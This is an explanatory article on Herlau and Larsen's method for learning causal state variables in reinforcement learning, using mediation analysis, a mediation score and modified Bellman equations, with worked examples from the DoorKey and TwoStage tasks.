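# Learning causal state variables that mediate task outcomes in reinforcement learning

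## Background: reinforcement learning, mediators and the key-and-door task

DoorKey is a small simulated task for testing reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent moves around a grid of squares. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms, one containing a key and the other a goal square. The agent must pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal before time runs out.

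The door came open in every successful attempt. Whether it opened is a yes-or-no fact about a whole attempt, and it explains much of why some attempts succeed and others fail. Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, proposed a method by which an agent could find this fact in its own experience, without a programmer telling it that doors matter. The agent learns a causal state variable, Z, which equals 1 if some condition on the environment's state held at any time during the attempt, and 0 otherwise.

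A good candidate for a causal variable is something that the agent can bring about and that changes its chances of success. Many facts that accompany success don't meet both conditions. Every successful agent was next to the goal at some point, but Herlau and Larsen note that getting next to the goal is no easier than reaching it. Any agent can immediately make "the agent turned left twice" true, but doing so has no effect on success. Mediation analysis, a part of causal statistics, provides a quantity that combines the two conditions, and the method is based on this quantity.

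### The rules of DoorKey

DoorKey belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of grid tasks. The Farama Foundation's official description, *Door Key*, lists seven actions, of which the task uses five: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up an object, and "toggle", which opens the door. The agent can pick up the key only when facing it and can open the door only when carrying the key, according to *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences* (2021). An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal or the step limit.

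An agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so it gets 0.55 if it uses half of its allowed steps. An agent that fails gets 0. Picking up the key and opening the door earn no reward. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and the Farama Foundation gives this sparsity as the reason classical reinforcement learning struggles with the task. An agent that starts with random moves must happen to pick up the key, open the door and reach the goal, in that order, before it receives any reward to learn from.

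The standard grids run from 5 × 5 to 16 × 16 squares, and the agent normally sees only a 7 × 7 window. Herlau and Larsen simplified the task by showing their agent the whole grid, giving a fixed reward of 1 for success and stopping each episode after 60 steps. They still found the environment surprisingly hard to explore. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) still uses the environment, in a 16 × 16 version with 500 steps where the key sometimes drops onto a neighbouring square after the agent picks it up.

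### States, policies and values

At every step, the environment is in some state. In DoorKey, the state consists of the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is open. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that is usually 0 in DoorKey. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In general, it assigns a probability to each action in each state.

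The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Larsen (2021), in *Programmatic agents and causal state abstractions*, writes it in the standard way, with a discount rate γ between 0 and 1:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The goal of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return. If success earns a reward of 1 and rewards are not discounted, a DoorKey policy's expected return is its success rate.

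A value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a particular policy. The values of neighbouring states hang together through the Bellman equation:

v(s) = E[R_{t+1} + γ v(S_{t+1}) | S_t = s]

In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. For example, if γ = 0.9, the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and the policy walks straight there, then the state one step from the goal has value 1, the state before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. The equation lets an agent learn before an episode ends. After each move, the agent can shift its estimate for the old state a little towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new one. Herlau and Larsen use modified versions of this equation to estimate the quantities in their method.

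They train their policies by actor-critic methods, which learn two functions side by side, usually as neural networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value function. Training makes an action more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it was worse. Simpler methods weight each action by the raw return of the episode, but Larsen notes that the resulting estimates can have a very large variance. Some methods are "off-policy", meaning they learn about one policy from experience that another policy produced.

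An agent with a good actor and a good critic may open the door every time. Its critic will assign higher values to states with an open door than to similar states with a closed one. But neither network represents the door separately, and the critic's values also reflect the agent's distance from the goal and the direction it faces. Identifying the door as what matters requires a different kind of model.

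### Causal graphs and mediators

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct influences as arrows. The simplest graph for mediation has a treatment X, an outcome Y and a mediator Z, which lies on a path from X to Y and carries part of the effect. In Herlau and Larsen's example, X is a pupil's extra classes, Y is his performance at the end of the year and Z is his extra study time. Arrows run from classes to study and from study to performance. A third arrow runs directly from classes to performance, because the pupil may learn something in class even if the classes don't change how much he studies at home.

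Judea Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses nearly the same example (an educational programme, homework and an exam score) to separate observation from intervention. If the programme is voluntary, well-motivated pupils are more likely to join, and they would have done more homework anyway. Comparing pupils who joined with those who did not therefore mixes the effect of the programme with the effect of motivation. Motivation here is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

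Pearl, a computer scientist whose work shaped much of this field, marks the difference with the symbol "do". E[Y | X = 1] is the average outcome among pupils who happen to be in the programme. E[Y | do(X = 1)] is the average outcome if someone puts pupils into the programme regardless of their inclinations, as a lottery would. A school needs averages of the second kind to measure the programme's effect.

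### Total, direct and indirect effects

How much of the benefit of extra classes comes through study? The definitions that Herlau and Larsen use go back to Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. They are counterfactual, which means that they refer to what would have happened to the same pupil under other conditions. Write x for the baseline (no classes) and x' for the alternative (classes). Y_x is the outcome that a pupil would have under x, and Z_x the amount of study that he would do under x. The less familiar term is Y_{x, Z_{x'}}: the outcome that he would have without classes if he nevertheless studied as much as he would have done with them. For a change from x to x', the three effects are:

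- Total effect: E[Y_{x'}] − E[Y_x]
- Natural direct effect (NDE): E[Y_{x', Z_x}] − E[Y_x]
- Natural indirect effect (NIE): E[Y_{x, Z_{x'}}] − E[Y_x]

To measure the direct effect, the school gives everyone classes but keeps each pupil's study at what it was without classes. To measure the indirect effect, it gives nobody classes but has each pupil study as much as he would with them. These effects are called "natural" because study varies from pupil to pupil, as it would in life. A direct effect can also be defined by fixing study at one level for everybody, but Pearl shows that indirect effects can't be defined this way, because no fixed value of the mediator removes the direct effect.

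His example of an indirect effect comes from employment law. The treatment is an applicant's sex, with men as the baseline, and the mediator is qualifications. The indirect effect is how much the hiring of men would change if they had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

The trouble is that nobody can observe Y_{x, Z_{x'}}. A pupil has either taken the classes or not, and if he has not, his record does not show how much he would have studied with them. Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that even a controlled experiment cannot supply the missing half. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected natural effects for nine years, until he found conditions under which ordinary data suffice. In the simplest case, where no confounder disturbs any of the three arrows, the indirect effect becomes what Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, writes as

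NIE = Σ_z E[Y | x, z] × (P(z | x') − P(z | x))

The first factor is the average outcome at baseline for each value z of the mediator. The second is the change in how often that value occurs when the treatment changes. Every term is an average or a frequency that one can read off from data. The direct effect has a matching formula, which keeps the mediator at its baseline frequencies and changes the treatment:

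NDE = Σ_z (E[Y | x', z] − E[Y | x, z]) × P(z | x)

### A worked example

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, let Z be 1 if a pupil studies and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the pupil passes.

| | Without classes (x) | With classes (x') |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pupils who study | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Pass rate among those who study | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Pass rate among those who do not | 0.50 | 0.55 |

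Without classes the overall pass rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.59. With classes it is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.76. The total effect is therefore 0.17.

Classes raise the pass rate by 0.05 both for pupils who study and for those who do not, so the direct effect is 0.05. To find the indirect effect, we keep the pass rates in the first column and change only the share who study, which gives 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.32 − 0.20 = 0.12. About seven tenths of the benefit of the classes comes from leading more pupils to study.

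Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because the classes help both groups equally. Suppose instead that the classes raised the pass rate of pupils who study to 0.95. The total effect would become 0.24 and the direct effect 0.08, while the indirect effect would stay at 0.12, since its formula contains only baseline pass rates. The remaining 0.04 comes from the interaction, because the classes now raise the pass rate more for pupils who study and also lead more pupils to study. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) avoids the remainder by measuring the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, which gives (0.95 − 0.55) × 0.4 = 0.16, and 0.16 plus 0.08 is 0.24. Pearl prefers to hold the treatment at its baseline, and Herlau and Larsen follow him.

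The natural indirect effect can be zero even when a treatment does not work without the mediator. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when he is treated with a drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If he gets the drug while his aspirin is held at its untreated level of zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does not help him either, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though he gets well when he is treated and takes both.

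In medicine or psychology, a researcher names the mediator first and then measures the indirect effect that passes through it. Herlau and Larsen instead search for a mediator that makes this effect as large as possible. The outcome Y is the agent's return. The treatment is the choice between two policies for the episode rather than a single action, because a fact such as "the door came open" depends on a long run of actions. For a yes-or-no mediator, the sum in Pearl's formula reduces to a product (0.3 × 0.4 in the first version of the school example). Their training procedure maximizes this product, called the mediation score.

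### Descriptive and generative variables

Much work on causality in machine learning looks for generative models, which produce the data step by step, with each variable determined by its causes and some random noise. For DoorKey, such a model would take the current grid and an action and produce the next grid, repeating this until the episode ended. The causal state variable is instead a descriptive summary of what happened, computed from the sequence of states, and plays no part in generating them.

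Herlau and Larsen take the distinction from a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf, and their own illustration is the chain from smoking to tar deposits to cancer. The variable "smoked at some time during the study" sums up years of a patient's life in one bit and is not itself a step in the biology of the disease. Larsen observes that at the molecular level, the immediate cause of a cancer would be something like the particular chemical reaction that damaged a gene, and it would be hard to find anything there to call "smoking". The term and the claim that smoking causes cancer both belong to a coarser level of description.

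This kind of summary loses a lot of information. One cigarette and thirty years of heavy smoking both set the variable to 1, and an agent cannot use "the door opened" to predict its position after its next move. The advantage is that nobody has to model how the grid changes from step to step. Pearl offers some support for this approach when he says that a mediation graph may omit millions of unobserved subprocesses without altering questions about the mediator's role. However, researchers choose his mediators, such as hours of homework, because they already have a meaning. A learned variable has no predefined meaning, so someone has to check afterwards what it corresponds to.

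### Where the method came from

An early version appeared as a preprint in 2020. It already applied interventions to whole policies, took its optimization target from mediation analysis and generalized Bellman's equations to estimate that target. Larsen writes that Tue Herlau, of the Technical University of Denmark, had been working on the idea for some time before the two completed the paper together. Larsen's doctoral thesis at the same university, dated August 2021, contains a draft of the paper. The final version by Herlau and Larsen appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in June 2022.

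Larsen's broader aim in the thesis was to build agents that can apply what they have learned to new situations. He thought that agents lacked abstraction, the ability to ignore details that make no difference. An agent that needs to open a front door should be able to register that it has the key without also registering that it is cooking dinner in the kitchen. Causal reasoning is a way to test which details can be ignored. For example, a cook who has only ever used red bowls can ask whether the meal would have turned out differently in a green one.

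In DoorKey, the method picked out the key according to the closing discussion of the thesis, but the opening of the door according to the 2022 paper. The two overlap heavily, since an agent needs the key to open the door, but an agent can pick up the key without ever opening the door.

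## How a candidate variable is defined and scored

A program searching for a causal state variable needs candidates it can adjust gradually and a score to rank them. Herlau and Larsen build the candidates from a function Φ, the detector, which gives each state a probability. A perfect detector for "the door was opened" gives 1 to every state in which the door is open and 0 to all others. They score the candidates with Pearl's formula for the natural indirect effect, replacing the extra classes with a choice between two policies.

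### From the detector to the variable

At each step t, an indicator Z_t takes the value 1 with probability Φ(s_t), where s_t is the current state, and the value 0 otherwise. The variable for the whole episode is the largest of these indicators:

Z = max{Z_0, Z_1, …, Z_T}

A single 1 anywhere in the episode makes Z equal to 1, and nothing that happens later can change it back.

With a perfect detector, Z is simply a fact about the episode. Early in training the detector is far from perfect and Z is partly a matter of chance, so two identical episodes may get different values. For a given sequence of states, the probability that Z equals 1 is

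P(Z = 1 | s_0, …, s_T) = 1 − (1 − Φ(s_0)) × (1 − Φ(s_1)) × … × (1 − Φ(s_T))

This probability changes smoothly with Φ, so a training procedure can improve the detector in small steps. However, small errors accumulate over an episode, so a useful detector has to stay very close to 0 in most states. If a detector gives a probability of 0.05 to every state, Z will come out true in about 95% of 60-step episodes, whether or not the agent goes near the door.

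Z can record that something happened, but not how often, for how long or in what order. Φ also depends only on the current state. An open door remains visible in the grid, so the detector can detect it at any later step. The grid keeps no record of past turns, so no detector can define "the agent turned left twice" unless the state includes a counter.

### Why the treatment is a choice of policy

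Herlau and Larsen call the return, Y, the most natural variable to put in the graph, since raising it remains the agent's eventual goal. The treatment is harder to choose. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *A reinforcement learning framework for dynamic mediation analysis* that most mediation research deals with subjects who each receive one treatment at one point in time. They study settings such as mobile health, where subjects receive treatments in sequence. A DoorKey episode looks like one of these settings, since the agent takes up to 60 actions and each could count as a treatment.

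Herlau and Larsen define the treatment as one decision that covers the whole episode, which is whether to follow policy a or policy b. They argue that no single action can reasonably be the treatment, because the candidate variable Z summarizes many states. For example, "toggle" opens the door in a few states and does nothing useful in most others, and whether it matters depends on all the actions that came before.

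A reviewer of the 2022 paper asked how a choice of policy could be a cause, since a policy is a rule rather than an event that happens in some episodes and not in others. The authors replied that the cause is the yes-or-no variable Π, which records which policy the agent follows, rather than the policy itself. An experimenter could set Π by tossing a coin before each episode, so that nothing in the episode could influence it. Any difference in average return between the two groups of episodes would then be an effect of the choice. Even with the coin toss, a difference in return between episodes with different values of Z might not be an effect of Z, because the agent's behaviour and luck determine Z during the episode.

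Dynamic treatment regimes in medicine are a close parallel, which Larsen mentions in his thesis. A regime is a rule that picks a patient's next treatment based on how the patient is doing. A trial can randomly assign patients to regimes, even though two patients under the same regime may receive quite different drugs.

The graph has the same shape as in the school example. The path Π → Z → Y means that the choice of policy affects the return by making Z true. The arrow Π → Y stands for any effect of that choice that doesn't go through Z, for example when one policy wastes fewer steps.

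### Two policies and the switch between them

The baseline, policy a (π_a), learns from the task's own reward. Policy b (π_b) learns instead from a reward for making Z true. If Z represents the door being open, policy b learns to open the door, but its reward doesn't train it to continue to the goal.

An agent that followed policy b for the whole episode would thus open the door and then have nothing to do. Herlau and Larsen solve this by switching back. If Π = b, the agent follows policy b until Z becomes true and policy a from then on. Their formula for the agent's behaviour at step t is

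- π = π_a, if Π = a
- π = (1 − Z_{0:t}) π_b + Z_{0:t} π_a, if Π = b

where Z_{0:t} = max{Z_0, …, Z_t} is 1 if the condition has been met by step t. If the door opens at step 22, then Z_{0:t} is 0 up to step 21 and policy b chooses the actions. From step 22 onwards it is 1 and policy a takes over. The second line is the combined policy.

With the switch, policy b only has to learn the part of the task that leads up to Z, and it often gets its reward well before the episode ends. The switch also means that once the door is open, the agent acts by the same rule whichever policy opened it. Policy a's success after opening a door is therefore a reasonable guide to the combined policy's success after opening one, though an imperfect one because policy b may open the door later, with fewer steps left.

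If Z never becomes true, the combined policy never switches, and the agent follows policy b for the whole episode. This doesn't change the outcome in the door task, since an agent that never opens the door fails anyway. It would matter in a maze with two routes to the goal if Z stood for "took the left-hand route". An agent that kept looking for the left-hand route and missed it would also miss the right-hand one, which policy a might have used. That loss is part of the direct effect of Π on Y, which the score does not include.

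### Deriving the score

Applied to DoorKey, Pearl's natural indirect effect is the change in expected return if the agent went on following policy a, but the door came open exactly when it would have done under policy b. With Π as the treatment, Pearl's formula reads

NIE = Σ_z E[Y | Z = z, a] × (P(Z = z | b) − P(Z = z | a))

Z has only two values, so the sum has two terms. The average return under policy a is y₁ = E[Y | Z = 1, a] when Z = 1 and y₀ = E[Y | Z = 0, a] when Z = 0. The probabilities that Z = 1 under policies a and b are p_a and p_b.

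1. The term for Z = 1 is y₁ × (p_b − p_a).
2. The probability of Z = 0 is 1 − p_b under policy b and 1 − p_a under policy a, so the term for Z = 0 is y₀ × ((1 − p_b) − (1 − p_a)).
3. The ones cancel, which leaves y₀ × (p_a − p_b), or −y₀ × (p_b − p_a).
4. Adding the two terms gives (y₁ − y₀) × (p_b − p_a).

In full, the mediation score is

(E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a))

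This is the form in the 2022 paper. Larsen's thesis follows the same derivation but swaps the two average returns in the last line. That must be a mistake, because it would give every useful and attainable variable a negative score, and his verbal explanation matches the form above.

The indirect effect is a simple product here because the mediator has only two values and the outcome gap comes entirely from the baseline. Indirect effects do not generally take this form, but epidemiologists also use it. *Estimating the natural indirect effect and the mediation proportion* gives the example of a gene variant, apolipoprotein E ε4, that may impair cognition partly by causing chronic cerebral infarction, a lasting brain injury from blocked blood flow. If the models are right and the identification assumptions hold, the indirect effect is how much an infarction changes the cognitive score, times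 how much the variant changes the probability of an infarction.

The score needs similar assumptions. Its first factor compares episodes in which the door happened to open with episodes in which it did not. If a confounder affects both the door and success, the product no longer equals the NIE.

### What each factor measures

Larsen sums up the two factors as "useful and achievable". The first, the outcome gap, involves only policy a and is large if episodes with Z go much better than episodes without it. The second, the rise in probability, is large if an agent that tries to make Z true does so much more often than one that simply pursues the task.

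Because the score multiplies the two differences, it would also be positive if both were negative. This could happen if Z stood for "the agent got stuck in a corner" and policy b got stuck less often than policy a. But policy b is rewarded for making Z true, so this could only last if its training had failed. If policy b is competent, the second difference is zero or above, and a high score requires a variable that goes along with success.

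Multiplying the factors matters because either one is easy to raise alone. Taking success itself as the variable gives a large outcome gap, and the rise in probability is large for anything the agent can do at will but rarely does otherwise, such as standing in a particular corner. Herlau and Larsen make the same point about states that policy b happens to visit but that do not affect the reward. The outcome gap for these states is close to zero, so the product is too.

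### Three candidates compared

This example uses invented numbers. Policy a reaches the goal in 20% of episodes, and success gives an undiscounted return of 1. The state contains whatever each detector needs, including a flag for whether the agent has moved. Each candidate has its own policy b, trained to make that candidate true.

| Candidate for Z | Outcome gap under policy a | P(Z = 1) under a | P(Z = 1) under b | Score |
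|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved at least once | 0.2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 |
| Door opened | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.12 |
| Goal reached | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.0 × 0.01 = 0.01 |

Moving is necessary for success, but policy a already moves in nearly every episode, which leaves little room for improvement. Reaching the goal has the largest possible outcome gap, but policy b is scarcely better at it than policy a. The door has the highest score, twelve times that of the goal and sixty times that of moving.

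If the two factors were added, "goal reached" would win instead, with a score of 1.01 against 0.70 for "door opened." Standing in a corner, with an outcome gap of 0 and a rise in probability of, say, 0.9, would also score higher than "door opened."

If the causal assumptions hold, the door's score of 0.12 is how much policy a's success rate would rise if the door opened in 80% of episodes rather than 50%. Policy a succeeds in 40% of the episodes in which it opens the door and in none of the others. If those rates stayed the same, its overall success rate would rise from 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

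All three candidates are necessary conditions: no episode succeeds without them. For such variables the score takes a simpler form. Every success falls among the episodes with Z = 1, so the outcome gap is the baseline success rate divided by p_a, and the score becomes

(success rate of policy a) × (p_b ÷ p_a − 1)

For the door this is 0.20 × (0.80 ÷ 0.50 − 1) = 0.12, as before. The success rate is the same for every candidate, so the best necessary condition is the one whose probability policy b increases by the largest factor, which depends on how well policy b learns. Suppose that policy a picks up the key in 60% of episodes. If the policy b for the key picks it up in 90%, "key picked up" scores 0.10, which is lower than the door's score. If it does so in 98%, the key scores about 0.127, which is higher. Two runs of the method could thus select different variables in the same task without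 any error in the scoring. This may be one reason why the selected variable is the key in the thesis and the door in the 2022 paper.

### Does the score exclude success itself?

Herlau and Larsen claim that the score rules out certain trivial variables, such as Z = Y, where the variable is the outcome itself. The outcome gap is then as large as it can be. But policies a and b would be training on the same target, so Herlau and Larsen conclude that the second factor "should be zero".

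With Z = Y the outcome gap is 1, and the score reduces to

P(Y = 1 | b) − P(Y = 1 | a)

The score for "goal reached" is the difference between the two policies' success rates. It is zero only if the policies are equally good at the task, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Two networks that start from different random weights seldom end up equally good. In the DoorKey experiment, policy a also trained alone before policy b and the detector began, so the two policies did not learn under identical conditions. The claim holds only if policy b gets no better at the task than policy a. In the table, policy b is better by one percentage point, so "goal reached" gets a small positive score. If policy b reached the goal in 35% of episodes, "goal reached" would score 0.15, higher than the door.

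The break-even point in this example is a success rate of 32%, the same rate that the combined policy for the door would achieve. The rates match because opening the door as policy b does and then following policy a is itself a way to reach the goal. A learner that always found the best policy for its target would find this policy or a better one. So if policy b came from such a learner, and open doors were worth as much under b as under a, "goal reached" would score at least as high as "door opened".

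The limits of learning, not the formula, therefore exclude Z = Y. The door variable can score higher than Y because a policy learns to open doors more easily than it learns to finish the whole task. This is plausible for DoorKey, where the reward for the door comes sooner and takes fewer correct actions. But it depends on the training procedure. One can test it by training a policy b on success itself with the same settings and comparing it with policy a. Herlau and Larsen's experiment includes a similar test, using a variable fitted to predict success. Policy b made that variable true no more often than policy a did.

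The supplement in Larsen's thesis describes a modified training target with an entropy term, added "to prevent trivial definitions of Z". Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a yes-or-no variable, it is highest, at 1 bit, when both values are equally likely, and 0 when the variable always has the same value. At the baseline frequencies in the table, "door opened" has an entropy of 1 bit and "moved at least once" about 0.08, so the term works strongly against variables that are almost always true. "Goal reached", with a baseline frequency of 20%, still has about 0.72 bits, so the term offers little protection against this variable, the one trivial variable to which a well-trained policy b could give the highest score.

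## Estimating the score from experience with modified Bellman equations

The mediation score contains two probabilities and two average returns. An agent can estimate the probabilities by counting how often Z comes true under each policy. The average returns are harder to estimate because E[Y | Z = 1, a] is an average over episodes in which the door opens at some point, and early in an episode the agent can't know whether it will. An ordinary critic doesn't help, because it averages over all possible futures, including those in which the door never opens.

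### Sorting episodes by Z

If the variable Z is fixed, the experimenter can run policy a for 1,000 episodes, separate those in which the door opened from the rest, and use the average return of each group to compute the score. Herlau and Larsen considered training a separate value function on each group, but rejected the idea because it gives no way to learn Z. Improving the detector in small steps requires knowing how the score would change if Φ gave some state a slightly higher probability. The sorted episodes don't provide this information, because a small change in Φ either leaves an episode in its group or moves it entirely to the other.

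This objection applies only if each episode must go entirely into one pile. Episodes could instead be split between the two. If the detector gives an episode a 90% probability of Z = 1, it would count as 0.9 of an episode in one pile and 0.1 in the other, and the averages would change smoothly with Φ. *Causal variables from reinforcement learning using generalized Bellman equations* (Herlau, 2020), the early preprint of the method, reports a preliminary attempt to estimate the score directly from simulated episodes. The attempt converged but was numerically much less stable than the recursive approach. A likely reason is that a whole episode supplies only one return, whereas a Bellman equation lets the agent correct its estimates after every step.

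### Three additional value functions

The recursive approach adds three functions to the ordinary value function v(s). Each applies to a moment when the agent is in state s and Z has not yet occurred:

- v∞(s) is the probability that Z will occur, now or at any later step.
- v₁(s) is the expected return from now on, given that Z will occur.
- v₀(s) is the expected return from now on, given that Z will not occur.

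In symbols, let Z_t^∞ = max{Z_t, Z_{t+1}, …}, which is 1 if the indicator equals 1 at step t or later. Then

v∞(s) = P(Z_t^∞ = 1 | S_t = s, Z_{t−1} = 0)

v_z(s) = E[G_t | S_t = s, Z_t^∞ = z, Z_{t−1} = 0], for z = 0 or 1

The condition that Z has not yet occurred matters for the combined policy, which changes its behaviour as soon as Z becomes true, but not for policy a, which behaves the same before and after Z occurs.

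At the start of an episode, these functions give the quantities in the score. For a start state s₀, v∞(s₀) is the probability that Z = 1, and v₁(s₀) − v₀(s₀) is the outcome gap. DoorKey has a new random layout in every episode, so the agent also has to average over start states. Herlau and Larsen's formula for TwoStage averages v₁(s₀) − v₀(s₀) over the start states and equates the result with the outcome gap. This is correct if Z = 1 is equally likely from every start state, as in TwoStage, but not in general.

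Suppose that half of all layouts are easy and half are hard. In easy layouts, policy a opens the door 90% of the time and then succeeds in 80% of cases. In hard layouts, the figures are 10% and 20%. The average of v₁ over layouts is 0.5, but 74% of all episodes where the door opens succeed, because nine out of ten of them have an easy layout. The layout is a confounder because it affects both the door and success, so the causal interpretation of the score depends on whether it uses 0.5 or 0.74.

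### Deriving the recursions

All three recursions come from the same case distinction: either Z occurs at the current step, with probability Φ(s), or it doesn't, and the agent moves on to a next state S′ and receives a reward R. For the probability of Z this gives

v∞(s) = Φ(s) + (1 − Φ(s)) × E[v∞(S′) | s]

The first term is the probability that Z occurs now, and the second is the probability that it doesn't occur now but does later. Z can't occur after the episode ends, so v∞ is 0 there. The discount rate γ doesn't appear because a door that opens late counts as much towards Z as one that opens early.

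For v₁, it is easier to begin with the product v∞(s) × v₁(s), which is the return that the agent collects on average if episodes without Z count as zero. Two cases contribute to it:

1. Z occurs now. The indicator depends only on the current state, so its value carries no further information about the future. The expected return is the ordinary v(s), and this case contributes Φ(s) × v(s).
2. Z doesn't occur now. The agent receives R and moves to S′. From there Z occurs with probability v∞(S′), and if it does, the expected return from S′ is v₁(S′). This case contributes (1 − Φ(s)) × E[v∞(S′) × (R + γ v₁(S′)) | s].

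Dividing the sum by v∞(s) gives the recursion:

v₁(s) = [Φ(s) v(s) + (1 − Φ(s)) × E[v∞(S′) (R + γ v₁(S′)) | s]] ÷ v∞(s)

In a state where Φ(s) = 0, only the second term remains, and the recursion is an ordinary Bellman equation with an extra weight of v∞(S′) ÷ v∞(s) on each next state. By Bayes' rule, this weight turns the usual probability of moving to S′ into the probability of moving there given that Z will occur. A next state gets more weight the more likely the door is to open from there, and zero weight if it can't open.

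The function v₀ has only one case, because Z must not occur now and must not occur later:

v₀(s) = (1 − Φ(s)) × E[(1 − v∞(S′)) (R + γ v₀(S′)) | s] ÷ (1 − v∞(s))

One can check the recursions by averaging v₁ and v₀ with weights v∞ and 1 − v∞, which must give the ordinary value function because Z either will occur or won't. Adding the right-hand sides with the same weights recovers the ordinary Bellman equation, since the factors v∞(S′) and 1 − v∞(S′) sum to 1. According to Herlau, the same approach extends easily to variables with more than two values and to action-value functions.

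### TwoStage by hand

TwoStage is a small random process that idealizes DoorKey. Its states fall into two groups, A and B, which correspond to the two sides of the door. Every episode starts in A and can end in success, with a reward of 1, only from B. There are no actions, so the only task is to estimate values.

The calculation is short when each group has only one state. From A, the process stays with probability 0.4, moves to B with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.2. From B, it stays with probability 0.4, succeeds with probability 0.4 and fails with probability 0.2. Let Z mean "entered B", so Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. There is no discounting.

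The ordinary Bellman equation gives the overall success rates:

- v(B) = 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × v(B), so v(B) = 0.4 ÷ 0.6 = 2/3
- v(A) = 0.4 × v(A) + 0.4 × 2/3, so v(A) = 4/9

In B, the variable is already true, so v∞(B) = 1 and v₁(B) = v(B) = 2/3. In A, the first recursion becomes

v∞(A) = 0.4 × v∞(A) + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0

which gives v∞(A) = 2/3. Two thirds of all episodes reach B. The recursion for v₁ then becomes

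v₁(A) = [0.4 × 2/3 × v₁(A) + 0.4 × 1 × 2/3] ÷ 2/3 = 0.4 × v₁(A) + 0.4

so v₁(A) = 2/3. Of the episodes that reach B, two thirds succeed. Finally,

v₀(A) = [0.4 × 1/3 × v₀(A) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 × 0] ÷ 1/3 = 0.4 × v₀(A)

and the only solution is v₀(A) = 0, as it should be, because no episode succeeds without entering B. The results are consistent: 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/9. The outcome gap is 2/3 − 0 = 2/3.

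The extra weights in the recursions amount to two altered versions of the process, one for episodes in which Z will occur and one for those in which it won't:

| Next step from A | All episodes | Z will occur | Z will not occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cross to B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fail | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

A less certain detector shows why these formulas are useful for learning Z. Let Φ(A) = 0.1 and Φ(B) = 0.9, so that the detector is usually right but sometimes fires in A or fails to fire in B. The same recursions give these values:

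| Value at A | Φ = 0 in A, 1 in B | Φ = 0.1 in A, 0.9 in B |
|---|---|---|
| v∞: probability of Z | 0.667 | 0.684 |
| v₁: return given Z | 0.667 | 0.616 |
| v₀: return without Z | 0 | 0.074 |
| Outcome gap | 0.667 | 0.542 |

The errors reduce the outcome gap because some episodes that never reached B now count as having Z, and some successful ones count as lacking it. The gap is now a smooth function of Φ(A) and Φ(B), so a training procedure can calculate which way to adjust each of them, which it could not do when the episodes were sharply sorted into piles.

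### Learning from single transitions

In the calculation above the transition probabilities were known. An agent that doesn't know them can shift its estimates a little towards a target after every move, as in ordinary value learning; the learning rate sets how far. It keeps a table with an estimate of each function for each state. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the target for each estimate is the right-hand side of its recursion, with the observed s′ and r in place of the average over next states. The target for v₁, for example, is

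[Φ(s) v(s) + (1 − Φ(s)) v∞(s′) (r + γ v₁(s′))] ÷ v∞(s)

In TwoStage, suppose the tables already hold the correct values. If the process crosses from A to B, the target for v₁(A) is (1 × 2/3) ÷ 2/3 = 1. If it stays in A, the target is 2/3, and if it fails, the target is 0. These outcomes have probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the average target is 2/3 and the estimate does not change on average. The agent learns about episodes that will reach B without waiting to see which ones do, and it uses every transition, including those in which the process fails.

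The 2022 paper by Herlau and Larsen misprints this target, with v∞ of the current state in the numerator where the recursion requires v∞ of the next state. In state A, the two factors of v∞(A) would then cancel and leave r + γ v₁(s′), an ordinary Bellman target without any condition on Z. The printed formula would therefore give v₁(A) = 4/9, the overall success rate, instead of 2/3. Herlau's preprint and the supplement in Larsen's thesis both have the next state, and the paper reports convergence to the correct values, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

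The experiment used TwoStage with the same probabilities as in the hand calculation, but with three states in each group. Herlau and Larsen supplied the detector for "the state is in B", leaving v, v∞ and v₁ to be learned. Herlau's preprint gives the settings as 50,000 episodes, a learning rate of 0.001 and no discounting. The estimates of v∞ converged to 2/3 in the three A states and 1 in the three B states, and those of v₁ converged to 2/3 in all six. The estimates of v₁ can settle only after those of v and v∞, because the target for v₁ contains both.

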